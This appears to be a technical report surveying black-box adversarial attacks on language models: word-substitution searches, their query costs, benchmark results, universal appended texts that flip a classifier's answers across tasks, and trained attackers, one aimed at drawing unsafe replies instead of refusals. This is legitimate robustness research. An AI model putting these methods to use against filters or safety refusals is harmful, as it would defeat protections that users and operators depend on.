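# Black-Box Search for Input Changes That Mislead Large Language Models Across Tasks

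## What a black-box attacker can see, change and search

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. Researchers described such inputs for image classifiers in 2013, and within a few years others were making them for programs that process text. Most of the work now concerns large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can classify documents, translate, answer questions or write computer code. People search for adversarial inputs partly to learn how reliable a model is, and partly because some models now protect other systems. For example, an email filter that relies on a model's verdict about whether an email is safe will fail if the sender can change that verdict.

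*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a harmless example using a film-review classifier built on BERT, an early language model from Google. The classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the rating to negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%, though a human reader would still take the phrase as praise.

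The classifier in this example is the target model, the model whose output the attacker tries to change. Swapping the word is a meaning-preserving transformation because the right answer is "positive" both before and after the swap.

### What comes back from the model

An attacker who holds a copy of the target model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can quickly find damaging words by computing a gradient, which shows how fast the model's error would rise as each part of the input's numerical representation shifts. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) explains that one backward pass through the model is enough to estimate the effect of every possible substitution. The attacker takes the dot product of the gradient with the shift each substitution would cause, then ranks the results. The estimate assumes that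 the error changes almost linearly around the original input. That assumption is probably false in most cases, but the searches usually succeed anyway.

A black-box attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights or gradients, so the attacker cannot use gradients to estimate what a substitution does. The attacker has to make the substitution, send the changed text and read the reply. This measures the effect exactly, but each candidate requires a query.

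An attacker can learn more from a query if the model returns probabilities rather than only a label. Suppose one substitution lowers the film-review classifier's probability for "positive" from 99% to 80%. The label hasn't changed, but the attacker knows that the replaced word matters and can build on the change. If the classifier returns only the label, the attacker can't tell a useful substitution from a useless one until the label flips.

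A model that returns only text is even harder to search against. The attacker has no score to guide the search and often no fixed label, so a person or a program has to read each reply and decide whether the attack worked. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, describe earlier attackers who either ran the search on a local model and hoped the result would transfer, or had another language model rate the attempts. Both the local model and the rating model can be poor matches for the target model's behaviour.

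Zhang and colleagues considered the text-only setting increasingly common, and large providers' documentation supports this. Programmers who want a model's probabilities request log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a page on running software written for OpenAI's interface with Claude models as recent as Opus 5.5, states that this request is ignored and that the matching field in the reply is always empty. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, lists log probabilities among the features its service does not support for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message saying that log probabilities are not supported, though support seems to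 have varied between models.

Access to log probabilities affects which attacks a researcher can run. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) attacked models that write code, using a search guided by drops in the model's confidence. They could run this search on GPT 4.1, which supplied log probabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did not, so they had to use an unguided search that tries transformations at random and checks only whether the model's code is wrong.

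Some newer products instead return only probabilities. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, takes a developer's question and a piece of content and returns a probability for each permitted answer. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev using only these probabilities, without access to its weights or the rules it uses to split text into tokens.

### What the attacker may change

A black-box attacker rarely controls the whole input. In the attack on Jev, the developer writes the question and the attacker writes only the content, as someone sending an email or publishing a web page would. Štorek and colleagues consider a malicious contributor to a software project who edits shared code that a coding assistant later copies into its prompt, leaving the victim's own request unchanged.

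Attackers have proposed many methods for changing the part of the input they control, and most share components. Morris and colleagues therefore describe every attack by four parts. The goal is the test for whether an output counts as a success. The transformation generates changed inputs, the constraints define which of these are valid, and the search method determines what to send next. The table describes three attacks this way. TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues published in 2019, produced the "spotless" example.

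| Part | TextFooler: words in a review | Štorek and colleagues: names in code | Liu and colleagues: text added to a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | any wrong label | generated code that fails a test | a correct "yes" turned into "no" |
| Transformation | swap a word for a near-synonym | rename a variable everywhere it occurs | append a short text and edit its words |
| Constraints | similar word meaning, same part of speech, similar sentence meaning | the program behaves as before, and no two names clash | at most 32 tokens, and no word that names the subject of the question |
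| Search method | greedy, most influential words first | greedy, over combinations of renamings | evolutionary, keeping the best 16 texts |

Attack goals are simplest for classifiers. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one. For models that write text, Roth and colleagues found no standard goal. Some attackers try to make a translation as bad as possible, while others try to insert one chosen word into it. Code is easier to judge than most writing because one can run it against tests.

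An attacker who substitutes words needs constraints that preserve the sentence's meaning. Substitutes often come from an embedding space, in which each word is a point and words from similar contexts lie close together. "Fast" and "slow" appear in similar contexts, so an attacker who simply takes near neighbours will sometimes reverse the meaning of a sentence and then wrongly count the model's new answer as an error. To prevent this, attackers use adjusted embeddings that push such pairs apart, and filters on part of speech or on the similarity of whole sentences.

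The choice of constraints also determines what counts as an adversarial input. Roth and colleagues discuss a published attack on a translation program, in which changing a temperature in the English sentence from 100°F to 102°F made the program write 22°C in the German. This change is allowed if the text only has to look unsuspicious to a human, but not if its meaning must stay the same. Under the stricter constraint, the attacker would have to look for a change like replacing "over" with "above".

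### The problem in symbols, and its size

Write x for the original input, y for its right answer and F(x) for the target model's answer, with F(x) = y before the attack. Let t stand for any transformation or chain of transformations, and C₁ to Cₘ for the constraints, each of which compares the original with the changed text and comes out true or false. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define the search space as the set of all changed inputs that pass every constraint:

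S(x) = { t(x) : Cⱼ(x, t(x)) is true for every j from 1 to m }

The attacker has to find an x′ in S(x) such that F(x′) ≠ y, while y is still the right answer for x′.

The search never checks that the right answer stays the same. Yoo and colleagues assume that it does for any text that satisfies the constraints, and how safe this is depends on the transformation. Renaming a variable consistently and without clashes doesn't change what a program does. Liu and colleagues argue that a text which never names the subject cannot change whether a document is about that subject, which is reasonable for questions about a document's subject. The assumption is less safe for synonyms. Roth and colleagues judged that automatic measures of similarity were not yet close to human judgement, so some of the "errors" a synonym attack finds may be correct answers to a sentence whose meaning has changed.

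Could the attacker just try everything in S(x)? Suppose the text has W words and each has T possible substitutes. Every word then has T + 1 options, counting the option of leaving it alone. The choices multiply, and one combination is the unchanged original, so the number of changed inputs is

(T + 1)^W − 1

A phrase of three words with two substitutes each has 3^3 − 1 = 26 changed inputs, few enough for anyone to try them all. A sentence of 20 words with ten substitutes each has 11^20 − 1, or about 6.7 × 10^20. Liu and colleagues ran 2,000 queries on Jev, a fast model, in about two minutes. At that pace, trying every changed input for one sentence would take more than a trillion years. Constraints shorten the list, but not by enough, since even one permitted substitute per word leaves 1,048,575 changed inputs for a 20-word sentence.

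Only 200 of the changed sentences differ from the original in one word, but 19,000 differ in two and 1.14 million in three. Practical methods therefore look at a tiny part of the search space and need some way of guessing where to look next. The space can also consist of changes other than word swaps, such as the renamings that Štorek and colleagues arrange as a Cayley graph. None of these methods is exhaustive, so a failed attack does not prove that the input is safe, because the search may have missed a change that would mislead the model.

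What guides the search is a score, a number that ranks the candidates. For classifiers Yoo and colleagues use

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

where F_y(x′) is the probability the target model gives to the right answer. The "perfect" review scores 0.01 and the "spotless" one close to 1. A greedy search takes, at each step, the change that looks best on this number at that moment.

A model that writes code has no single probability of being right, so Štorek and colleagues average the log probabilities of the tokens in its output. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average of their natural logarithms is about −0.34, and a lower figure means less confidence. Without averaging, a long output would look less confident than a short one merely because it has more tokens. This score is less direct than a classifier's because it measures the model's confidence in its output, and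 the search relies on earlier research which observed that correct answers tend to come with higher confidence.

### Two meanings of "task-agnostic"

Researchers use the term "task-agnostic" for two different things, a search method and a text that a search has found.

A task-agnostic method works on any task once someone supplies the score and the test of success. For example, Morris and colleagues point out that a researcher can turn TextFooler against a translation program by writing a new goal and keeping the other three parts of the four-part description (the transformation, the constraints and the search). Štorek and colleagues called their search task-agnostic in this sense in the first version of *XOXO* (2025).

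In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a small model to propose substitutions. They use the same implementation for two tasks. In the first, the target model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the second, it answers questions, and the attacker wants an unsafe reply instead of a refusal. Between tasks, they change only the attacking model's training reward and the test of success. The inputs the attacking model finds do not carry over by themselves, and the attacker still runs a new search for every sentence.

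The other use of the term describes the finished attack. *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses "task-agnostic" for an attack in which one altered image misleads a model on several tasks, such as naming what is in the picture and finding similar pictures. Liu and colleagues found the equivalent for text. They searched for a short text on one set of scientific papers, where the question to Jev was about computer science. They then appended the same text, with no further search, to documents from five other collections, where the questions were about other matters, such as whether a news item concerned sport. It flipped 90–100% of the answers.

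Older classifiers each had one task, so a text could hardly mislead one of them across tasks. Jev takes its task from the developer's question, so a text that misleads it regardless of the question can also work against applications the attacker has never queried. In this report, a "universal text" is one that misleads one model on many inputs without a new search, and "task-agnostic method" refers only to a way of searching.

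### Success rates and query budgets

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate:

attack success rate = inputs on which the attack reached its goal ÷ inputs attacked

Researchers usually attack only inputs that the target model first answered correctly, because the others are already wrong. Štorek and colleagues, for instance, measure the share of correct outputs that become incorrect. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and the attack flips 120 of those answers, the success rate is 120 ÷ 160, or 75%. Many papers instead report post-attack accuracy, the share of all inputs that the model still gets right after the attack, which here is 40 ÷ 200, or 20%. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Dividing the 120 flips by all 200 questions would give a success rate of 60% for the same attack.

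A success rate also means little without the query budget, the largest number of inputs the attacker may send to the target model in one attack. Queries cost money and take time, and providers limit how many a customer can send. Chen and colleagues report a post-attack accuracy of about 2% within 20 queries on the sentence-judging task, but that count excludes the queries they ran offline against cheap models to train the attacking model. Yoo and colleagues varied the budget, up to 3,000 queries per input on short texts and 20,000 on long restaurant and shop reviews. On the reviews, the methods that led after a few queries were no longer ahead at the end.

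## Five search methods on the same word substitutions

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published several new methods of searching for word substitutions that mislead a classifier. Most came with new substitutions or constraints, so a higher attack success rate could come from a better search or from a larger search space. In 2020, Yoo and colleagues separated these two effects by running the main search methods with the same substitutions, constraints and target models.

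In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection, to turn 97% of a film-review classifier's correct answers into wrong ones. A greedy search with the same substitutions reached 52%. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), Di Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic algorithm. TextFooler discards texts that a sentence encoder rates as too far in meaning from the original, while Alzantot and colleagues discarded words that a language model rated as unlikely in their context. The two methods searched different sets of texts, so the comparison couldn't show which search was better.

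Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, took substitutes from BERT itself. BERT reads the whole sentence, with the original word still in place, and predicts which other words could stand in that position. They reported more successes than earlier attacks, with fewer words changed. But according to the catalogue of attacks by Morris and colleagues, BERT-ATTACK and TextFooler use the same kind of search, so any advantage over TextFooler probably came from the substitutes and constraints. (Later attackers trained models specifically to propose substitutions.)

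### Greedy search and its cheaper version

A greedy search tries every permitted substitute for every word, one at a time. It sends each changed text to the target model, keeps the one with the best score and repeats this from the new text. It stops when the model's label changes or no permitted change remains. In the benchmark, no search could replace the same word twice.

This takes many queries. With W words and T substitutes per word, each round takes up to W·T queries, and there can be up to W rounds, so the total grows as W²·T. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of queries.

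Greedy search with word importance ranking, the method in TextFooler, avoids most of this by ranking the words before it tries any substitutes. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. Then it tries substitutes for one word at a time, from the largest fall to the smallest.

Take the sentence "The friendly waiter brought delicious soup", and suppose a classifier rates it as positive with a probability of 0.96. All the probabilities in this example are made up. Leaving out "the", which attackers normally don't change, the deletions might give:

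| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| friendly | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| soup | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| waiter | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| brought | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The search restores the full sentence and begins with "delicious". If "tasty" gives a "positive" probability of 0.71 and "flavourful" gives 0.58, it keeps "flavourful". The classifier still answers "positive", so the search moves on to "friendly". "Kindly" gives 0.56 and "amiable" gives 0.54, so it keeps "amiable". Finally, it tries "stew" and "broth" for "soup". "Broth" lowers the probability to 0.47, and the answer changes to "negative".

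The attack took 12 queries: one for the original sentence, five for the deletions and six for the substitutes. A full greedy search that made the same three changes would have needed 25, because it tries substitutes for every remaining word in each round. With ranking, the number of queries grows only as W·T, so the difference is much larger on a long review.

The attacker can also rank the words by replacing each one with a marker for an unknown word instead of deleting it. Another method, PWWS, takes into account how much the best substitute for each word would improve the score as well. This gives a better ranking, but the attacker has to try all the substitutes before changing anything.

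### Keeping more than one text

The ranked search changed three words in the example, but two might have been enough. If "tasty" and "amiable" together gave 0.45, they would flip the answer, but the search would never find this pair because it dropped "tasty" as soon as "flavourful" looked better. A full greedy search would miss the pair for the same reason.

A beam search is less likely to miss the successful pair. It works like a greedy search but keeps the best b texts after each round instead of one, where b is called the beam width. With b = 2, it would keep both the "flavourful" and the "tasty" versions, provided no other single change scored better, and would find the successful pair in the next round. A greedy search is a beam search of width 1, and a wider beam needs up to b·W²·T queries.

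The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a larger population, usually 60 texts, and adds chance. It runs as follows:

1. Make 60 copies of the original text. In each copy, pick a word at random, favouring words with many substitutes, and put in the substitute that scores best.
2. Score all 60 texts. Stop if the best one misleads the target model.
3. Otherwise, carry the best text over unchanged and fill the other 59 places with "children". Each child has two parents, drawn at random with better-scoring texts more likely to be chosen, and takes each word from one parent or the other with equal probability.
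4. Change one more word in each child, as in step 1, and return to step 2. Give up after 20 rounds.

If one parent contains "tasty" and the other "amiable", a child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both. The attacker tries up to T substitutes for each of p texts in each of g rounds, so the number of texts to test grows as g·p·T. Many of these texts are repeats, and Morris and colleagues found that storing the target model's earlier answers made the genetic algorithm run five times faster. Researchers still use genetic algorithms to test classifiers, for example in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

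Particle swarm optimisation also uses a population of texts, but it changes the existing texts instead of producing offspring from them. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from a method inspired by flocks of birds. The search records the best version each text has reached and the best version found by the whole swarm. In every round, a text may copy some words from its own best version and some from the swarm's.

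Zang and colleagues changed the balance between these as the search went on. The chance that a text moves towards its own best version falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run, while the chance that it moves towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The texts therefore spread out at first and gather around the most promising one later. A text can also receive a random change, with probability

max(0, 1 − 2 × the share of words already changed)

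A text with a quarter of its words changed has a 50% chance of another random change, and a text with half its words changed has no chance of one. This limits how far the texts drift from the original.

In the version Yoo and colleagues tested, the search scores every possible single-word change to each text, then chooses one at random, with better-scoring changes more likely. The number of queries therefore depends on the number of words again, and grows as g·p·W·T.

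The table applies these formulas to a sentence of 20 words with ten substitutes for each word. The figures are rough upper limits, since a search stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Search | Cost grows as | Queries for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with importance ranking | W·T | 200, plus 20 for the deletions |
| Greedy | W²·T | 4,000 |
| Beam, width 8 | b·W²·T | 32,000 |
| Genetic, 60 texts and 20 rounds | g·p·T | 12,000 |
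| Particle swarm, 60 texts and 20 rounds | g·p·W·T | 240,000 |

### The benchmark

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. They used 1,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, 500 much shorter film reviews and 1,000 pairs of short sentences from a dataset called SNLI. For each SNLI pair, the model has to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They published no LSTM results for SNLI.

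Each search ran in three search spaces, which took their substitutes from different places:

- the kind of adjusted embedding space that TextFooler uses
- WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms
- HowNet, a database that labels words with basic units of meaning called sememes, so that words with the same labels can replace each other

In all three spaces, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the changed text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity. Some steps in the original genetic and particle swarm programs could break such constraints because the programs didn't check them. Yoo and colleagues added the missing checks so that no search could use texts that the others couldn't.

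The 15 comparisons covered two models on two datasets and BERT alone on the third. The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries. The numbers in brackets are average queries per successful attack. "Random order" is a control that works like importance ranking but takes the words in random order.

| Search | Embedding space | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
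| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Particle swarm optimisation and beam search were the most successful methods overall. On average, the swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as a beam search of width 8 (10.8 times if one extreme case is included), and its success rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher. Almost all of that gain came from the Yelp reviews. On the two datasets of short texts, it averaged about 0.1 percentage points.

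The genetic algorithm performed worse than its reputation suggests. It beat the beam search of width 8 in only one of the 15 comparisons, and it used more queries in 11 of them. Alzantot and colleagues had found that it easily beat a greedy search, but they compared it with a weak version that picked the words to change at random.

Importance ranking is more useful on longer texts. On Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, its success rate was within 1.3 percentage points of a full greedy search's, with a tenth of the queries. On the shorter film reviews, also with HowNet, it succeeded on 53.6%, compared with 78.6% for the greedy search. Ranking can also use more queries than it saves. With embedding substitutes on SNLI, a full greedy search needed an average of seven queries, while the ranked search needed 22, most of which were probably used to delete words for the ranking. These deletion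 queries are also why random order does better than ranking by deletion when the query limit is smallest.

PWWS had higher success rates than the other rankings, but in eight of the 15 comparisons it used more queries than the full greedy search it was meant to shorten.

Beam search also had the advantage of changing the fewest words. On the Yelp reviews that every method successfully attacked with HowNet substitutes, it changed 2.5% of BERT's input words on average, compared with 6.3% for the particle swarm. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. For long texts where the amount of computation doesn't matter, they recommend beam search or the particle swarm.

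### The permitted changes can matter more

In the table, changing the permitted substitutions (across a row) usually makes a bigger difference than changing the search (down a column). Beam search of width 8 succeeded on 42.7% of the Yelp reviews with embedding substitutes and on 95.6% with HowNet. Even random order with HowNet succeeded on 72.3%, compared with 47.2% for the particle swarm with embeddings, and it used 279 queries instead of 20,279. The worst search with HowNet also beat the best search with embeddings for both models on every dataset tested.

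HowNet probably helps because it offers many more substitutes. Zang and colleagues counted an average of 11 to 14 per word from HowNet, depending on the dataset, and about three from either WordNet or their version of the embedding method. A sentence with ten replaceable words has about a million possible versions with three substitutes per word, and about 138 billion with twelve.

Some of those extra words are questionable. For "pie", WordNet had no synonyms, while HowNet's suggestions included "cheese" and "ham". Swapping one food for another doesn't usually change whether a review is positive, but it can easily change whether one sentence follows from another.

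Loosening the constraints has a similar effect. Zang and colleagues reran the genetic algorithm against BERT on short film-review sentences, with looser limits on word distance and fit with the context. Its success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. But people still gave the changed sentence its original label in only 56.5% of the successful attacks, down from 74.5%. Many of the new successes were therefore probably not mistakes by BERT.

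The choice of search still matters in some cases. Against BERT on the same film-review sentences, Zang and colleagues found that switching from a ranked greedy search to the particle swarm added about 16 percentage points, with substitutes from either WordNet or HowNet. Switching from WordNet to HowNet added only about ten. On SNLI, the choice of substitutes mattered slightly more than the choice of search. Part of the swarm's large lead may be due to ranked search being a weak baseline on short texts, as the benchmark's film-review results also suggest.

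### Why greedy search does so well

Averaged over the 15 comparisons, greedy search came within about two percentage points of a beam search of width 8, even though it keeps only one text per round. A possible explanation is submodularity, the mathematical property of diminishing returns.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, applied it to attacks on text. Let S be the set of words that the attacker may change, and let f(S) be the highest probability of the wrong answer that the attacker can reach by changing only those words. Adding a word to S can never lower f, because the attacker can always leave that word alone. The function is submodular if, for any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any word w outside Y,

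f(X with w added) − f(X) ≥ f(Y with w added) − f(Y)

In other words, permission to change one more word helps less when the attacker can already change many others.

If f has this property, a greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose the attacker may change m words. In any round, making all m of the best solution's substitutions in the current text would close the gap in f between that text and the best possible one. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from making each substitution alone add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes 1/m of it or more. The greedy search picks the best available substitution, so it does at least as well. After m rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

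That still doesn't guarantee a successful attack. If the best possible changes would raise the probability of the wrong answer from 0.04 to 0.70, the greedy search is only guaranteed to reach about 0.46, which isn't enough to flip the label when there are two possible answers.

Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two simplified networks, under strict conditions. The first is a convolutional network, which processes a text in small windows. The windows must not overlap, the output weights can't be negative, and every permitted substitution must push the output in the attacker's direction. The second is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit. The proof doesn't cover BERT, and it's easy to imagine exceptions in real text. For example, two substitutions that have no effect separately might flip the answer together. This would violate submodularity, because the second substitution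 has more effect once the first is in place.

Yoo and colleagues nevertheless suggested that attacks on transformers (the family of networks that includes BERT and most of today's large language models) "may be approximately submodular". They didn't test the idea directly. The small gap between greedy and beam search fits it, but beam search can also miss good combinations, so the gap doesn't show that greedy search is close to the best possible result. On Yelp reviews with embedding substitutes, the particle swarm misled BERT on 47.2% of reviews and the greedy search on 39.5%, so greedy search missed some successful attacks.

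Some evidence also suggests that searches do worse when they change one word at a time. Lei and colleagues built a search that considers up to five words together in each round, using gradients to choose them. On news articles, it misled a convolutional classifier 45.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% for an ordinary greedy search. However, they had left some random noise on in the classifier, and they thought this partly explained the result, because noise can hide the small effect of changing a single word.

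### The same searches on large language models

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects results for several of these attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo from an existing benchmark, PromptBench. Four of the attacks use greedy search with importance ranking, so they differ mainly in what they're allowed to change. TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK replace words, DeepWordBug misspells them, and TextBugger can do either.

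| Attack | Success on reading questions (SQuAD 2.0) | Success on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 78.6% | 35.3% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 65.3% | 38.0% |
| TextBugger | 16.1% | 34.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 6.7% | 33.1% |

The permitted changes made a very large difference on the reading questions, as they had for BERT, but hardly mattered on mathematics. The attacks also have different constraints, so the substitutions may not account for the whole difference.

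Zhang, Li and colleagues also proposed their own search, which doesn't use the target model's probabilities. It hides certain verbs and plural nouns, gets a ranked list of replacements from BERT, and moves up or down the list to keep the new text's similarity to the original near 0.8. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 62% of the short arithmetic problems that the model had solved before the changes, but on only 20% of reading questions. The search starts from the middle of a list of 13,000 candidates, so many of its replacements are unlikely to be synonyms, and some may change the right answer to an arithmetic problem.

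Unguided edits seem to have very little effect on models of this generation. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that uses fixed kinds of edit, such as typos and synonyms. The attack misled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on at most 1.15% of the texts they had classified correctly.

The searches in the benchmark all need a score, and many providers no longer return the probabilities needed to compute it. An attacker can instead ask the model how confident it is. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler and TextBugger to use the confidence that the model states in its reply. Another of the paper's attacks can delete a word, swap it with its neighbour or replace it with a synonym. For a replacement, it tries five close synonyms and keeps the one that lowers the stated confidence most, if any of them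 lowers it. These searches can target the user's question, the developer's instructions or the worked examples in the prompt.

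## Training a model to propose the substitutions

The searches in the benchmark start from scratch with every text. A genetic algorithm that has misled a classifier on a thousand reviews does no better on the next one, because it keeps no record of which substitutions worked. An attacker can instead train a model on the results of earlier attempts, so that the model's first suggestions are good and the search needs fewer queries.

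Models that propose substitutions are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. This method has been used to train text attackers since at least *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (2017). In *Learning to Attack*, Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) applied it to one sentence at a time. Their attacker begins by choosing words and substitutes at random, then shifts the odds towards changes that lower the target model's confidence. Against RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, it needed 39 queries on average with HowNet substitutes, compared with 72 for the particle swarm. But it didn't carry over what it learned from one sentence to the next. Zang and colleagues also tried starting with an attacker trained in advance, and found that when the target model returned probabilities, the improvement was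 marginal for the extra time it took.

RL-ATTACK, the method of Chen and colleagues, relies on exactly this kind of advance training.

### A small trainable part on top of BERT

The attacking model is a copy of BERT. For each position in a text, BERT produces a list of 768 numbers that represents the word in context. A final stage, the projection head, turns this list into a probability for each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. The tokens with the highest probabilities at a word's position can serve as substitutes for that word, much as in BERT-ATTACK.

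Chen and colleagues train about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million parameters and freeze the rest. The trained parameters are all in the head. Most form a 768-by-768 matrix, and the others include one number for each token. Training can therefore change which tokens the model ranks highest, but not how it processes the sentence.

In training, the attacker picks positions at random, draws a token for each from its own probabilities, and sends the changed text to the target model. The reward is

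r(x′, x) = α · [F_y(x) − F_y(x′)] + (1 − α) · similarity(x, x′)

where F_y is the probability the target model gives to the right answer, as before. The similarity comes from a sentence encoder, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and the similarity is 0.80, the reward is 0.30 with α = 1 and 0.55 with α = 0.5. In their final configuration, Chen and colleagues set α to 1, so the attacker earned nothing for staying close to the original meaning.

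The attacker needs to know how to adjust its own weights to earn more. Let A(x′ | x) be the probability that it turns x into x′. Its average reward on x is the sum of A(x′ | x) · r(x′, x) over all possible x′. The gradient of A equals A times the gradient of log A, so the gradient of this sum is the average of r · ∇ log A over the texts that the attacker itself produces. It can estimate that average from a batch of b texts, with one changed version of each:

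∇R ≈ (1/b) Σᵢ r(xᵢ*, xᵢ) · Σⱼ ∇ log A(tᵢⱼ* | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ* is the changed version of text i, and tᵢⱼ* is the token drawn for position j. The inner sum covers only the changed positions. This method, called policy gradient, uses gradients only from the attacking model. From the target model it uses only r, a single number that the attacker can calculate from an ordinary reply.

A positive reward makes all the tokens drawn for that text more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If the attacker changed three words and only one mattered, all three get the same credit. This evens out over many texts, but it makes training noisy. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward on that text, so that tokens become more likely only if the reward exceeds the baseline. The formula for RL-ATTACK has no baseline. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing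 Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, used one for a model that rewrites whole sentences, and their results still varied a lot between training runs.

### One attack, step by step

During training, the attacker picks positions at random. Once trained, it ranks the words by influence, measured by deleting each in turn as TextFooler does, and changes only the top K. For each of these words, it takes the N most probable tokens from the trained head and tries them on the target model. In the language-inference experiments, K was 3 and N was 40.

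Suppose the target model is given "A woman in a red coat is feeding pigeons in the square." and has to say whether "A woman is feeding birds outdoors." follows from it. The model correctly answers yes, with a probability of 0.94. (The example and its numbers are made up.) The second sentence has seven tokens, counting the full stop, so the ranking takes seven queries. Deleting "birds" lowers the probability most, followed by "outdoors" and "feeding".

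The search begins with "birds". The head might suggest "animals", which gives 0.91, then "them", which gives 0.85, and then "ducks", which gives 0.12 and changes the answer to "contradiction". The search stops there, after 11 queries. If none of the 40 candidates had changed the answer, the search would have kept the one that gave the lowest probability and gone on to "outdoors". It could have used at most 128 queries: one for the original, seven for the ranking and 120 for the candidates.

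The program counts this as a success, but pigeons aren't ducks, and "contradiction" is a reasonable answer to the new sentence.

### How much does training add?

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on SNLI and on MNLI, a harder dataset for the same task with sentences from speech, fiction and government reports. MNLI has a matched test set, with the same kinds of text as the training data, and a mismatched one with other kinds. The researchers trained an attacker for each benchmark against the BERT classifier it would later attack. During training, the attacker could change both sentences of a pair, but in the tests it could change only the second, called the hypothesis.

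The table gives post-attack accuracy, with average queries in brackets. The untrained version runs the same attack with BERT's original head.

| Attack | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK, trained | 2.03% (13) | 0.90% (15) | 0.80% (16) |
| RL-ATTACK, untrained | 5.73% (18) | 3.00% (14) | 2.10% (32) |
| TextFooler | 4.00% (60) | 9.60% (78) | 8.30% (86) |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.73% (16) | 7.90% (19) | 7.00% (24) |

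(The same comparison includes attacks that see only the label, which reached 1.3–2.9% with 1,000 queries each.)

The trained attacker did best in all three columns, but the untrained one was already very strong. Li and colleagues reported that their BERT classifiers were right on 89.4%, 85.1% and 82.1% of these test sets before any attack. If the classifiers in the new experiments started from about the same level, the untrained attacker caused 96–98% of the total fall in accuracy. The trained attacker misled the classifier on roughly two thirds of the few pairs that were left.

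That improvement is probably not due to chance, because the differences are between 1.3 and 3.7 percentage points, while the trained attacker's standard errors are between 0.28 and 0.54. But these standard errors come from splitting the test data into ten parts, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the attacker were retrained.

Training also had a mixed effect on the number of queries, halving them on the mismatched set and saving five on SNLI but adding one on the matched set. If the averages include the queries used for ranking, those must account for most of the total. According to *Is BERT Really Robust?*, hypotheses average eight words on SNLI and 11 or 12 on MNLI, which leaves the trained attacker only about three or four queries for substitutes. It usually succeeds with one of its first few suggestions and rarely gets near the limit of 40 per word.

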